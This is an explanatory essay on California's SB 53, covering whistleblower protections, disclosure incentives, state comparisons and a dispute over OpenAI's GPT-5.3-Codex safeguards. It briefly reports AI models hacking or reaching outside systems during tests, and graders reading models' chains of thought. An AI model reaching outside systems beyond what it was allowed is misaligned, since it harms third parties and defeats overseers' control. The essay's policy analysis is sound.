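Employees can sometimes expose a false claim that no outsider could check. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing covered employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Since a materially misleading safety statement violates the law, someone who knows that a system card is materially misleading can report it.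 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a mistake in the reward code may not qualify. Late amendments removed contractors, even though some of them review models' outputs. Disclosures to journalists are not covered either. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A covered employee could take such a warning to the Attorney General under SB 53, but would have to rely on other laws for protection if they gave it to a newspaper.

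New York's Act has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois protects employees who raise safety concerns and creates confidential ways to report those concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A whistleblower can only report what someone inside the company has noticed. Anthropic's staff did not know for some time that graders could read several models' reasoning, so even perfect whistleblower protection would not have revealed the error sooner. Whistleblowers are more useful against deliberate deception and ignored warnings, which audits may miss if managers decide what the auditor sees.

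### Do penalties make companies say less?

Lawyers may advise a company to publish only the required summaries, because it cannot be penalised for a false statement it never made. This advice is more likely because SB 53 encourages fuller disclosure but does not require it. If companies followed it, a law against misleading claims would leave outsiders with less evidence.

Events since January 2026 don't suggest that AI companies have generally stopped disclosing safety problems. In that time, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally graded chains of thought, and they and Meta reported that their models had reached outside systems during tests. SB 53 may even encourage corrections, because a company that knowingly leaves an error uncorrected can no longer easily claim good faith.

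However, this evidence is weak because Anthropic and OpenAI were already more open than many of their competitors, and nobody knows what they would have published without the law. A better test would compare the same companies' disclosures before and after the law took effect. The 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues could serve as the baseline.

The objection is stronger for promises about future conduct. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words. The Future of Life Institute found weakened pledges to pause at four companies, but the penalties cannot explain all of these changes. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to competitors. Competition may also explain some of the later changes.

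An early dispute over SB 53 shows how vague wording can protect a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if a model with this rating could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

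The accusation was not an official finding, and the two sides mostly disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, which more tests of the model would not have settled. Outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI had kept its promise if the framework had named the test for long-range autonomy and the score that triggered the safeguards. Companies have little reason to be that specific while a vague promise is legally safer, so a regulator would probably have to require it.
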